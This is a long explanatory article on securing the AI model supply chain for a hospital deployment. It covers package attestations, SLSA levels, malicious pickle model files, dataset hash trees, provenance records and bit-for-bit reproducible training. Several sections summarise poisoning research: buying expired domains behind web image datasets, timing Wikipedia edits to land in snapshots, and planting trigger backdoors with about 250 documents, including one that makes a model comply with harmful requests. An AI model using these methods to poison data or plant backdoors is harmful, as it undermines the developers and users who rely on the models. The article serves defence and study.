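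The easiest defence is to wait before installing new releases. Pip and the newer installer uv can both ignore releases younger than, say, three days, which would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks by a wide margin. Waiting works because other people install the release first and some of them notice the malware, so it protects less well if everybody waits or the malware is hard to notice. The fake torchtriton package stayed up for about five days, so a three-day wait would have protected only those who installed it early on. Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI recommends also using a scanner for known vulnerabilities, and two common update tools skip the wait for security updates.

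### Attestations and the SLSA levels

PyPI's attestations link a file to the workflow that published it. A project first registers that workflow with PyPI as a Trusted Publisher. At release time the workflow proves its identity to PyPI and receives an upload token that expires within minutes, so there is no long-lived token to steal. Through Sigstore, the workflow uses the same identity to sign a statement containing the file's name and hash. If the statement passes PyPI's checks, PyPI publishes it next to the file. When PyPI launched the system in 2024, pip did not verify these statements, so users needed a separate tool to do so.

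In March the attacker had a token but no access to such a workflow, so they could not have produced an attestation. But LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers only afterwards, so its earlier releases had no attestations either, and a missing one would not have seemed unusual. By October LiteLLM had set up both Trusted Publishers and attestations, and the attacker used them.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework that Google started and OpenSSF now maintains, ranks builds by how hard their provenance is to forge. The current build levels run from 0 to 3.

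- **Level 0** means no provenance at all.
- **Level 1** requires a provenance record that describes how the package was built and from what. Nobody has to sign it. It is meant to catch mistakes, such as a release made from the wrong commit, and an attacker can forge it with a text editor.
- **Level 2** requires a hosted build service that writes and signs the record itself. This is aimed at tampering after the build. Someone who swaps the file on its way to the archive, or uploads another with a stolen token, cannot produce a matching signature.
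- **Level 3** requires the service to isolate builds from one another and to keep its signing key out of reach of the steps that the project defines. It is meant to stop tampering during the build by another customer of the service, and to stop a project's own staff, or a thief with their passwords, from forging the record.

An early draft of SLSA included a fourth level, removed in 2023, that required two-person review of every change. SLSA now covers control of the source code in a separate track.

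Level 3 protects the key that signs provenance, but not other secrets that a project gives its build, such as a PyPI token in a setting that every tool in the job can read. A poisoned scanner could steal that token, and an attacker could use it to upload a package. The package would lack valid provenance, but only users who require valid provenance would be protected.

Valid provenance can also accompany a bad package. Suppose the build service fetches the right commit and starts the right script, but while the script runs, a poisoned tool in the same job adds a line to a source file on disk. The service then hashes the finished package and signs a statement that this workflow, starting from this commit, produced these bytes. The statement is true, but checking it won't reveal the added line. An attacker who controls the build service itself can also sign false statements.

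The October attack was cruder. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the container image's build records listed the lookalike repository as the source. Users whose software compared that name with the expected one would have rejected the image, even though its signature was valid. That check would have worked partly by luck, because the attacker had owner-level access to LiteLLM's real repositories and could have put the malware there, in which case the name would have matched.

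### Rebuilding the package

Rebuilding a package from source and comparing it with the published version can reveal tampering even if the release pipeline is compromised. In both attacks the official source code was clean, so a rebuilt package would have lacked the malware and differed from the one on PyPI. LiteLLM did something similar after March by downloading its older releases and comparing their contents with the matching Git commits. This comparison is fairly easy for Python because much of a package is source text that the build copies unchanged. Compiled parts are harder to compare because a different compiler version produces different bytes.

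Rebuilding every package before each update would be a lot of work for the hospital, and most organisations won't do it. Using a lockfile and waiting a few days before updating would have stopped both attacks with very little effort. A rebuild can also catch malware that nobody notices during the wait, but it can't catch code that an attacker has slipped into the official source.

The hospital can also reduce the number of packages it has to check. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of the Python package that the model maker Mistral supplies to its customers. LiteLLM also connects to Mistral, but it sends plain web requests and had never installed the package, according to its *Security Update* on the attack.

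### Model files that run code when loaded

Some model files are programs. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's general method for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python's loader carries out to rebuild an object. One instruction fetches a function by name, and another calls it with chosen arguments. Legitimate files use these instructions to recreate the arrays of weights, but an attacker can write a file that uses them to run an operating-system command during loading.

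Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default loaded only the kinds of object that weights need and refused other functions. The same release fixed a flaw that let a file run code even with that restriction switched on. Scanners that search pickle files for dangerous functions help somewhat, but in early 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found malicious models on Hugging Face that had escaped the site's scanner. The files were deliberately broken after the harmful part, so Python's loader ran the attacker's code before reporting an error.

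Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, contains no instructions for the loader to execute. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists each array's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest is raw numbers. A 2023 audit by the security firm Trail of Bits found no flaw that let a file run code. It did find gaps in the checks that allowed one file to be valid in two formats at once, and the developers fixed them.

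The numbers in a safetensors file can still encode a backdoor, and the tokenizer and configuration remain separate files with the weaknesses described earlier. Converting an old pickle file requires loading it once, so the conversion should run on an isolated machine. In 2024 HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious pickle to take over Hugging Face's public conversion service and tamper with other people's models. As with quantised copies, the publisher's signature does not cover the converted file.

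Custom code is the larger gap. Some models need their own Python files because Hugging Face's library does not yet support their design. The configuration names those files, and the library runs them if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option, even when the weights are in safetensors. The hospital should read the code, copy it into its own repository and load it from there. If it has to fetch the code from the hub, it should specify an exact commit. It should also check whether the configuration points to a second repository and, if so, specify a commit for that one too.

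### Building the image that runs the model

In practice the hospital installs all this software as one container image. Nearly the same procedure works for training and for serving:

1. Choose the base image by digest, the hash of a manifest that covers every layer of files. A tag such as `latest` is a label that its owner can move. In October the `latest` tag on LiteLLM's images served the malicious build for about two and a half hours, while a digest recorded earlier would have kept returning the earlier image.
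2. List every input with its version and hash: system packages, compilers, Python packages, GPU libraries and the serving program. Include tools that run only during the build. LiteLLM had pinned the packages in its official image, but not the scanner.
3. Copy the inputs to an internal store and build without network access. If the list is incomplete, the build fails.
4. Fix the dates and the order of files, as the Debian volunteers did.
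5. Build on two machines that share no administrators or passwords, and compare the digests. If they differ, a tool called diffoscope can show where.
6. Sign the digest, and let servers start the image only by that digest.

Matching digests are good evidence that the image was not tampered with on either machine, but a rebuild does not check the inputs. For system packages, the hospital can consult Debian's public rebuild results.

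The compiler is on the list because of an attack that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in 1984. He altered a compiler so that it inserted a backdoor into the login program and copied the malicious code into any new compiler it compiled. He could then delete that code from the source, and it survived in the binary. David A. Wheeler later worked out a test for this attack. The tester compiles the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect binary. If the build is reproducible and the bytes match, any hidden malicious code would have to be present in both compilers.

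The hospital can apply this kind of scrutiny to open-source compilers, but much of the GPU software is closed-source. NVIDIA distributes its main mathematical libraries as binaries, which the hospital can pin by hash but not rebuild. PyTorch is open-source, but compiling it takes hours and the result will probably not match the official file bit for bit, so the hospital can compare two of its own builds with each other but not with the official one. Some serving programs also compile GPU code when they first run and store the result outside the image, so the image's digest does not cover it.

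The driver is also outside the image. NVIDIA published the source of the part that runs in the operating system's core in 2022, but the rest is still closed, and the usual container setup uses the host machine's copy of that closed part when the image starts. Two servers with the same image digest can therefore run different driver code. The GPU firmware, the processor's microcode and the firmware of disks and network cards come from their makers as signed binaries. The hospital can record their versions, hash the files it installs and check the makers' signatures, but it can't rebuild them because it doesn't have the source code.

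## Recording the training data and the steps that made the model

A lockfile can pin every package in a training image, but it doesn't identify the data the training script read. A label such as "clinical corpus, version 3", from the earlier example, doesn't reliably identify it either, so a useful record identifies the data by hash. For a corpus of a million files, a tree of hashes works better than one long manifest.

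### Fixing a dataset with a hash tree

Training teams usually store a corpus as shards, large files that each contain many documents. Suppose a publisher has eight shards. It hashes each one to get h1 to h8, then hashes these values in pairs. The hash of h1 followed by h2 is h12, and the other pairs give h34, h56 and h78. Another round gives h1234 and h5678, which are hashed together to give the root. This is the same Merkle tree that transparency logs use, with shards in place of log entries. The publisher only has to sign the root.

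To check that shard 3 belongs to the set, an auditor needs the shard, the signed root and three more hashes:

1. Hash shard 3 to get h3, and combine it with the supplied h4 to get h34.
2. Combine h34 with the supplied h12 to get h1234.
3. Combine h1234 with the supplied h5678, and compare the result with the signed root.

Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of shards it can hold and adds one hash to the proof. In a set of 1,048,576 shards (2²⁰), the proof for one shard contains 20 hashes. With SHA-256 that is 640 bytes, while a flat manifest would need about 34 MB for the hashes alone. If the publisher replaces one shard, it recomputes only the hashes on the path from that shard to the root.

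*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed internet standard, builds the tree over single documents instead of shards. A publisher can then prove to a court that one document was in the corpus without handing over the others. However, the proof reveals the hash of a neighbouring document. If that document is short, such as a line from a patient's record, someone could guess its text and confirm the guess by hashing it. Adding a secret random value to each document before hashing prevents this.

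A copyright owner more often wants to know whether a book is absent, and an ordinary hash tree cannot prove that. A tree with sorted entries can, by showing that the entries that would come just before and just after the book are adjacent. The proof would mean little, though, because a copy of the book with one extra space has a different hash and could still be in the data.

Training shuffles data from several providers into the same batch, so the Sentry system of Gan and Ghodsi attaches a hash to each data point and checks it as the data reach the GPU. Besides hash trees, Sentry supports lattice hashing, which turns each block into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The hash of two combined datasets is the sum of their separate hashes, and a maintainer who deletes some data can subtract the hash of that data. The sum gives no short proof that a particular shard belongs to the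 dataset, so lattice hashing suits a team that checks its own data better than one that has to satisfy auditors.

### Why a list of web addresses fixes nothing

For reasons of copyright, privacy and storage, the maintainers of many image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves. A hash of the list can confirm that users have the same addresses, but not that they downloaded the same pictures. LAION-5B, a list of five billion images, came with hashes of the addresses and captions but not of the pictures.

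Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how cheaply an attacker could exploit this. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them and serve new pictures from the old addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of a smaller list, LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Another list, COYO-700M, took nearly a year to collect, and by the day it came out, expired domains costing less than $1,000 hosted 0.1% of its images.

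To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any pictures. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the set) in a private copy of LAION-400M. The model they trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts.

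They found no sign that anyone had used the attack. In the dataset for which they had the original images, the only domain that matched the pattern belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

Wikipedia needs a different attack because it distributes snapshots of its actual text. An attacker edits an article just before the snapshot reaches it. Volunteers may undo the edit minutes later, but the snapshot keeps it. At the time of the study, English Wikipedia took snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, went through the articles in a fixed order and published its progress. An attacker could therefore predict when it would reach an article:

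predicted time = start of this snapshot + (article's time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

Most predictions fell within about 30 minutes of the time the researchers later reconstructed, and about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. The attack costs almost no money because anyone can edit Wikipedia. But Wikipedia limits the rate of edits and bans abusers, so an attacker is unlikely to reach those shares. The researchers made no edits to test the estimate.

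By the paper's May 2024 revision, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, had published SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers had also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. Publishing hashes also isn't enough if download scripts don't check them, and most of the popular scripts for two older face datasets that already had hashes didn't check them.

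Strict checking also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset called Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing, but a hash mismatch doesn't show whether a change was harmless or an attack. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, don't solve the problem, because an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes the check.

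For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed taking articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors. Editors would catch 90% of bad edits in a day, compared with 50% in five minutes.

### What 250 documents can do

A hash can prove that a dataset hasn't changed since the hash was taken, but it can't reveal damage that was already there, such as a malicious edit in a Wikipedia snapshot. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from an industry group best known for its labels on edited and AI-made photographs, tells users to check a dataset's hash to make sure no poisoning attack has modified it. This check only detects poisoning that happens after the hash is taken.

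Earlier work assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, with extra runs at half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

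Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a trigger phrase, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish after seeing the trigger and normal text otherwise. Gibberish was measured by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of 50 meant the output was visibly damaged.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the trigger then raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model. The effect was much the same in both, although the smallest model's share was about twenty times larger.

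Two more sets of experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the trigger made a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that the trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

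An attacker who could get malicious edits into even a small fraction of Wikipedia's articles would have far more than 250 documents. But Souly and colleagues put the poison straight into the training data, so it never had to get past the filters that training teams use, which might well remove pages of random tokens. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the main training run survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

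Later writers have overstated the result. Sharif says it shows that about 250 documents can compromise models "of any size", but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the trigger produced only simple behaviour. Kaneko's theorem, described earlier, doesn't settle how serious the threat is, because it covers attackers who control only the labels of training examples, whereas these attackers write whole documents.

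Once someone discovered the poisoned data, a dataset hash would still help investigators confirm that they were searching the model's training corpus and find other models whose records list the same shards.

### A provenance record for one model

Suppose the publisher of the hospital's summarising model made it by fine-tuning an existing base model on clinical notes. A full record would have these entries:

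| Entry | What the record contains | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Root hashes of the raw data and of the cleaned data | Someone replaces the files behind a version label |
| Preprocessing code | Commit, and digest of the container image | A filter adds or drops documents unnoticed |
| Training code | Commit, and digest of the container image | The script changes after its review |
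| Configuration | Settings, random seeds and the order of the data | The same code and data produce a different model |
| Base model | Hash of its signed manifest, and its own record | A backdoor arrives with the base model |
| Fine-tuning steps | One record per step, with hashes of what went in and came out | Someone adds a step that nobody lists |
| Output | Hash of the manifest of the released files | The record describes some other model |

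The record should include the order of the data, which is easy to forget. C2PA warns that an attacker can poison a model by changing the order of clean examples during training, or how the team divides them between training and testing. The record should also include the location of each input. Liu and Tsai make a similar point about quantisation tools, noting that a hash identifies the program, but someone on another type of machine cannot use the hash to create an equivalent build.

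In practice several teams produce these entries over several months, so each step needs its own signed record. *Atlas* (2025) describes a system in which each step's record contains the hashes of its inputs' records, and a transparency log stores all the records. If someone later changes the record for the cleaned dataset, its hash will no longer match the one in the training record. C2PA suggests treating checkpoints the same way, with the previous checkpoint and the training data as inputs to each one.

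### Inventories and signed evidence

Several formats can hold at least part of this record. CycloneDX and SPDX began as formats for software bills of materials, which list the components of a program. Both now also cover models, through CycloneDX's ML-BOM and SPDX's AI profile. C2PA uses a signed manifest that lists an artefact's "ingredients". Sharif's draft links signed records of the training data, the weights, the quantised copy, the deployment and each answer the model gives.

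| Format | Training data | Code and settings | Base model and later steps | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycloneDX ML-BOM | Lists datasets, with or without hashes | Lists frameworks and configurations | Ancestors and variants of a model | Optional |
| SPDX AI profile | Links a model to its datasets, with or without hashes | Settings, and a written account of the training | Links between parent and derived models | Separate from the list |
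| C2PA | Hashes of files or of whole collections | Can be added | Base model, fine-tuning data and checkpoints | Built in |
| Sharif | Root hash, number of documents and tokens, statements on licences and poison screening | No fields for training code or settings | Quantised copies, but not fine-tuning | Built in |

The first two formats are mainly inventories, which the hospital can use to find the models that may be affected when a dataset turns out to be bad. Without a signature, anyone who handles the file can edit it. C2PA makes this point about SPDX version 2.3 and offers its own signature as the remedy. Sharif says that CycloneDX and SPDX provide no cryptographic verification, which is too harsh, since both can store hashes and a publisher can sign the file.

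A signature on an inventory shows who vouches for it, but the entries may still be wrong. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating bills of materials or signed build records as automatic proof that a system is safe. It also describes a tool that generates an ML-BOM from a running system and marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved. Those marks would be very useful to the hospital, because "trained on dataset X" is almost always a declared entry.

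Sharif's draft looks like the most complete of the four, but it has a large gap. The record for the weights contains the hash of the record for the data, but no field describes the code that produced the weights from the data. A publisher could sign a clean corpus, train on something else and link the two records without breaking any rule of the format. Entries such as "all licensed: true" are also only claims.

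The draft also has no official standing. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. This one has a single author and expired on 2 October 2026. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), another single-author draft, proposed standard claims about model integrity and the origin of training data. It had an expiry date in August.

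### Who signs the record

CoSAI recommends a "claimant model", in which every claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A", whether it concerns a hash, how a model was made, or a test score. The hospital first decides whether it trusts A, and it lowers that trust if a claim proves false. This gives a publisher with a reputation a reason to be honest, but it does not help the hospital discover a false claim. If a publisher leaves a dataset off its list of training data, nothing obvious in the weights reveals the omission. CoSAI also says that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". This is hard to believe, because a plaintiff could use a signed list of training data as strong evidence against the publisher.

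If the trainer writes the record, every hash in it can be correct while the account as a whole is false. The root matches the listed data and the output hash matches the weights, but only the trainer's word connects them. A record is stronger when a build service that the trainer cannot alter writes and signs it, as at SLSA level 3. For training, such a service would have to do roughly the following:

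1. Hash the dataset and give the training job read-only access to it.
2. Start the container image by its digest.
3. Block network access, so that the script cannot fetch other data.
4. Hash the weights when the job ends, and sign all the hashes with a key that the job cannot reach.

A trainer who wanted to hide a dataset would then need the operator's help or a flaw in the service. *Atlas* follows this idea by placing the signing program inside the cloud platform that runs the training. That suits a small firm fine-tuning a model on rented machines. A large developer that trains on its own cluster is both trainer and operator, so an outsider must trust it to keep its researchers away from the signing key.

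### Derived models and lineage read from the weights

When the hospital fine-tunes a model on its own letters, it becomes a producer too. Its record should name the base model and the new dataset, and CoSAI suggests including what the hospital verified about the base model. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that works only with one base model. C2PA allows publishers to describe it either as a fine-tuned model or as one of two models working together, so two accurate records of the same adapter can differ.

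Many publishers keep no such record, or a false one. A page on Hugging Face can claim that a model was trained from scratch when it is a modified copy. In April 2026 Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that looks for family resemblance in the weights themselves. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes how it works. The kit first compares the configurations of two models and treats identical architectures as related. If that leaves doubt, it computes five signals from the weights:

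- The geometry of the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text. Their relative positions are particular to one training run and survive fine-tuning.
- The sizes of those embeddings, which reflect how often words appeared in the training data.
- The values in the small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning barely changes.
- The way the magnitude of the weights varies from the first layer to the last.
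- A direct comparison of weights in matching layers. Models from separate training runs show almost no correlation.

The kit combines these into a score from 0 to 1. It leaves the tokenizer out of the score because unrelated models often use the same one.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. At a threshold of 0.70, it classified 96.4% correctly, with a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%. Those rates work out to three missed related pairs and one false match. The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised copy. Its errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers. Cisco calls these errors a basic limit of comparing weights in pairs.

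The test is small, and Cisco ran it on its own tool. The kit can also search a database of about 150 base models, and at the test's error rate of one false match in 56, each search would produce two or three false matches. The kinds of pair Help Net Security describes don't include copies that someone has tried to hide, for example by reordering the neurons in a layer, which changes the file but not the model's answers. The first stage is also a little worrying, since two teams can train the same architecture independently.

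Even a correct match shows only that two models share an origin. It does not show which model came first, what data either was trained on, or whether someone added a backdoor. But the hospital can make the comparison without the publisher's cooperation and use it to test a claim such as "trained from scratch".

### What law and official guidance require

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has required the maker of a new general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, using an official template. In the summary, the maker must list large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text. The maker must also keep a technical file for regulators on where the data came from, how it selected and cleaned them, and how it trained the model. Makers of open-source models are exempt from the technical file unless the model poses systemic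 risk, but they must still publish the summary.

The EU has separate rules for documenting the training data and methods of high-risk AI systems, which include some medical ones. It has postponed these rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material.

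None of these rules requires a hash of the data or a signature on the record, so a publisher can comply with an unsigned inventory. Sharif maps his draft to several articles of the AI Act, including Article 12 on record-keeping. But Article 12 covers the logs a high-risk system keeps during use, so a hash of the training data doesn't help meet it.

Official security guidance goes further than the law. *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published in May 2025, recommends hashing and signing training data and keeping a signed, append-only record of changes. It also recommends that anyone who publishes a list of web data include a hash of the content at each address, as Carlini and colleagues had proposed. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital that wants the root hash of a model's training data has to ask for it in the contract.

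## Making a training run repeatable to the last bit

A signed record of the data and code used to train a model can still be false. To test it, someone could repeat the recorded steps and compare the hash of the result with the published one, as Debian's volunteers do with packages. For most models, the hashes will differ even when the record is accurate, because the second run produces slightly different weights. The hashes don't show whether the difference came from rounding or from a backdoor.

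### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation. Suppose a machine keeps three. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01:

(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

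GPUs work in binary and keep more digits, but the same thing happens in the last bits of long sums, and training consists mostly of long sums. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a small difference spreads to later steps. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one model on the same data on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, using each maker's own matrix software. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, already differed between the two at the first step. Over 200 steps the typical gap was about 1%, and the largest was 20%. Those runs used a 4-bit number format, which is more sensitive to rounding than BF16, the 16-bit format common in training.

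A GPU splits a sum across thousands of threads, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. In some kernels (the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU), each thread adds its part as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on timing and can change between two runs on the same machine.

Chips can also differ in how they multiply two numbers and add a third, which training does constantly. A chip can do this in two instructions and round twice, or in one "fused" instruction and round once. For example, 1.01 × 1.01 is 1.0201. If a chip keeps three digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 in two instructions, it rounds the product to 1.02 and gets 0, while the fused instruction gives 0.0001. Compilers for different chips differ in when they use the fused instruction. Chips also differ in how they handle subnormals, which are numbers so close to zero that they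 are slow to compute with. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the data, and a difference in these numbers is much larger than a rounding error. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-1B* that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU draw three different sequences from the same seed. Even on one NVIDIA GPU, the way the software divides the work determines which thread draws which number.

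Changing the number of GPUs changes both the data order and the sums. Data loaders, the programs that feed text to the GPUs, usually repeat the same order for a given number of workers but use a different order when that number changes. Each GPU computes part of each sum, and the GPUs combine these parts over a network. NVIDIA's library for this, NCCL, uses a method that depends on message size, the number of GPUs and the shape of the network.

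The software may also choose a different kernel. An autotuner times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, so a small difference in timing can change the arithmetic. cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library for matrix multiplication, picks a kernel based on the matrix dimensions, using rules that users can't see. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, warn that a driver update can also change the bits, because the driver, which is not part of the container image, sometimes generates the final machine code when a program loads.

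Similar effects are one reason hosted models can answer the same question differently even with random sampling turned off. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes this problem.

### Three goals and what they cost

People who call a training run reproducible may mean that it gives the same weights when the same machines repeat it, when a different number of GPUs share the work, or when it runs on another maker's hardware. A deterministic run gives the same weights when repeated on the same machines. A bitwise reproducible run also gives the same bits on different hardware, which is much harder to achieve. Sources don't use these terms consistently. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* uses "reproducible" for a run with fixed seeds on the same hardware and software, while Donaghy and colleagues reserve it for identical bits on different hardware.

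Repeating a run on the same machines mostly requires the right settings. vLLM's *Reproducibility* lists them for Megatron, NVIDIA's training software. The user turns on Megatron's deterministic mode, removes a fast attention package, forbids non-deterministic kernels and fixes how NCCL combines sums. PyTorch's deterministic mode swaps in repeatable operations and stops with an error where none exists. According to Yang and colleagues, its guarantee covers one release on one platform. Rhyner and colleagues put the overhead of determinism in Megatron Core, the library inside Megatron, at about 2%.

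The overhead is low enough that the hospital could easily use such a mode when it fine-tunes a model on its own letters. It would have to keep the same type of GPU, the same driver and the same library versions for as long as anyone might want to repeat the run.

EasyScale, a 2023 system, handles changes in the number of GPUs when each GPU holds a copy of the model and processes part of the data. It always adds the copies' results in the same order. Rhyner and colleagues list its overhead as under 1%, rising to 236% when results must also match across different types of GPU.

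OPEN-1B and CertiSum aim at the hardest goal, identical bits on another maker's hardware.

| System | What it keeps identical | Reported cost | Baseline | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Repeated runs | About 2% more time | Non-deterministic training | 8-bit and 4-bit formats; model size not listed |
| EasyScale | Repeated runs, and changes in the number of model copies | Under 1% more time | Non-deterministic training | One type of NVIDIA GPU |
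| OPEN-1B | Replay on other makers' hardware | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long | Ordinary PyTorch in BF16 | 1.61 billion parameters, 8 to 48 NVIDIA GPUs |
| CertiSum | Repeated runs, different splits and other makers' hardware | 11.8 to 60.5% more time on larger inputs | The same 4-bit training without exact sums | 8 to 14 billion parameters, 1 to 4 AMD GPUs |

The figures can't be ranked directly because their baselines differ too much. CertiSum's percentages, for example, are relative to 4-bit training, which is faster than the BF16 training used as the baseline for OPEN-1B's figures.

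### OPEN-1B: one order for every operation

The company Gensyn released the model OPEN-1B in September 2026, along with its training data, code and checkpoints saved every 100 training steps. It trained the model on 400 billion tokens with 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The training arithmetic uses RepOps, Gensyn's library of operations that give bit-for-bit identical results on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs.

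RepOps adds numbers in the same order on every chip, even where another order would be faster. It never fuses a multiplication with an addition, and it sets subnormals to zero everywhere because Apple's GPUs do so by default. Donaghy and colleagues describe a general rule that getting the same bits on a group of machines requires making them all behave like the least capable one. For random numbers, RepOps computes the value at position *i* directly from the seed and *i*, so the value doesn't depend on which thread requests it.

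OPEN-1B also defines its training data as one long sequence of windows, *W*₀, *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on, before assigning any of them to a GPU. Three random generators determine the sequence:

1. The first chooses which source, such as web pages or code, supplies the next document.
2. The second shuffles the shards within each source.
3. The third shuffles the documents within each shard.

Their seeds depend on the run's seed and, where relevant, the source's name, the shard and the number of earlier passes through the data, but not on the size of the cluster. Gensyn hashed the source's name with SHA-256 because Python's built-in hash function gives different values each time a program starts. The loader joins the chosen documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens.

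It then assigns the windows to GPUs in turn. In a cluster of *R* GPUs, window *m* goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder of *m* divided by *R*. Window 30 goes to GPU 30 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 6 in a cluster of 24, but it contains the same text and belongs to the same training step. This part of the method is reaching mainstream software. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that produces identical batches for any number of GPUs if the data recipe stays the same. The loader fixes the data the model trains on, but the arithmetic can still differ.

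The sums between GPUs also need a fixed order. In OPEN-1B's training, each GPU first adds up its own contributions. The eight GPUs in a machine then add theirs in numerical order, and the six machines combine their totals in a fixed pattern of pairs. Combining totals between two machines took 1.13 times as long as with NCCL. Between six it took 3.54 times as long, because pairing works best when the number of machines is a power of two. Because the order is fixed, a single computer can simulate the 48 GPUs one after another and get the same sum, which lets outsiders audit individual steps.

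Imitating 48 GPUs on one computer differs from training on any number of GPUs. A cluster of 24 would see the same data, but to match the original bits it would also have to group its sums as the 48 did. Donaghy and colleagues claim that the result doesn't depend on the number of devices, but they report no replay on a different number, as Rhyner and colleagues note. Their evidence comes from restarts. Engineering problems broke the run into seven segments, and after each restart the cluster repeated some steps, so Gensyn could compare the new hashes with the old ones. This is good evidence that training is deterministic on one cluster, but not that other hardware would produce the same bits.

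Rhyner and colleagues list a running time of 5.2 to 6.8 times that of BF16 training under cross-hardware replay, but Donaghy and colleagues measured training speed, not the speed of replaying a step. They compared reproducible training that did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers with ordinary PyTorch in BF16. With BF16 on both sides, the reproducible version took 12.2 times as long on one machine and, by the same measurements, 8.8 times as long on six. Those figures also leave out the hashing of the model's state after every step, which Gensyn did in the real run. With hashing, the 8-bit version on six machines processed about 169,000 tokens a second, compared with 1,136,000 for PyTorch, a ratio of 6.7.

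The slowdown reduced the model's quality because Gensyn could train it on only a tenth of the tokens used for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo scored 31.9. The 8-bit arithmetic probably reduced quality too, since a BF16 run on the same data ended with a loss about 0.2 lower.

Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps, Gensyn's library, as proprietary. Matching results from two chips can't rule out a fault in the library, because both chips run it.

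### CertiSum: sums that come out the same in any order

CertiSum, published in November 2026, makes the order of additions irrelevant. If the machine in the first example kept four digits while adding, no addition would need rounding, and both orders would give 1.008. Rounding once at the end would then give 1.01 either way.

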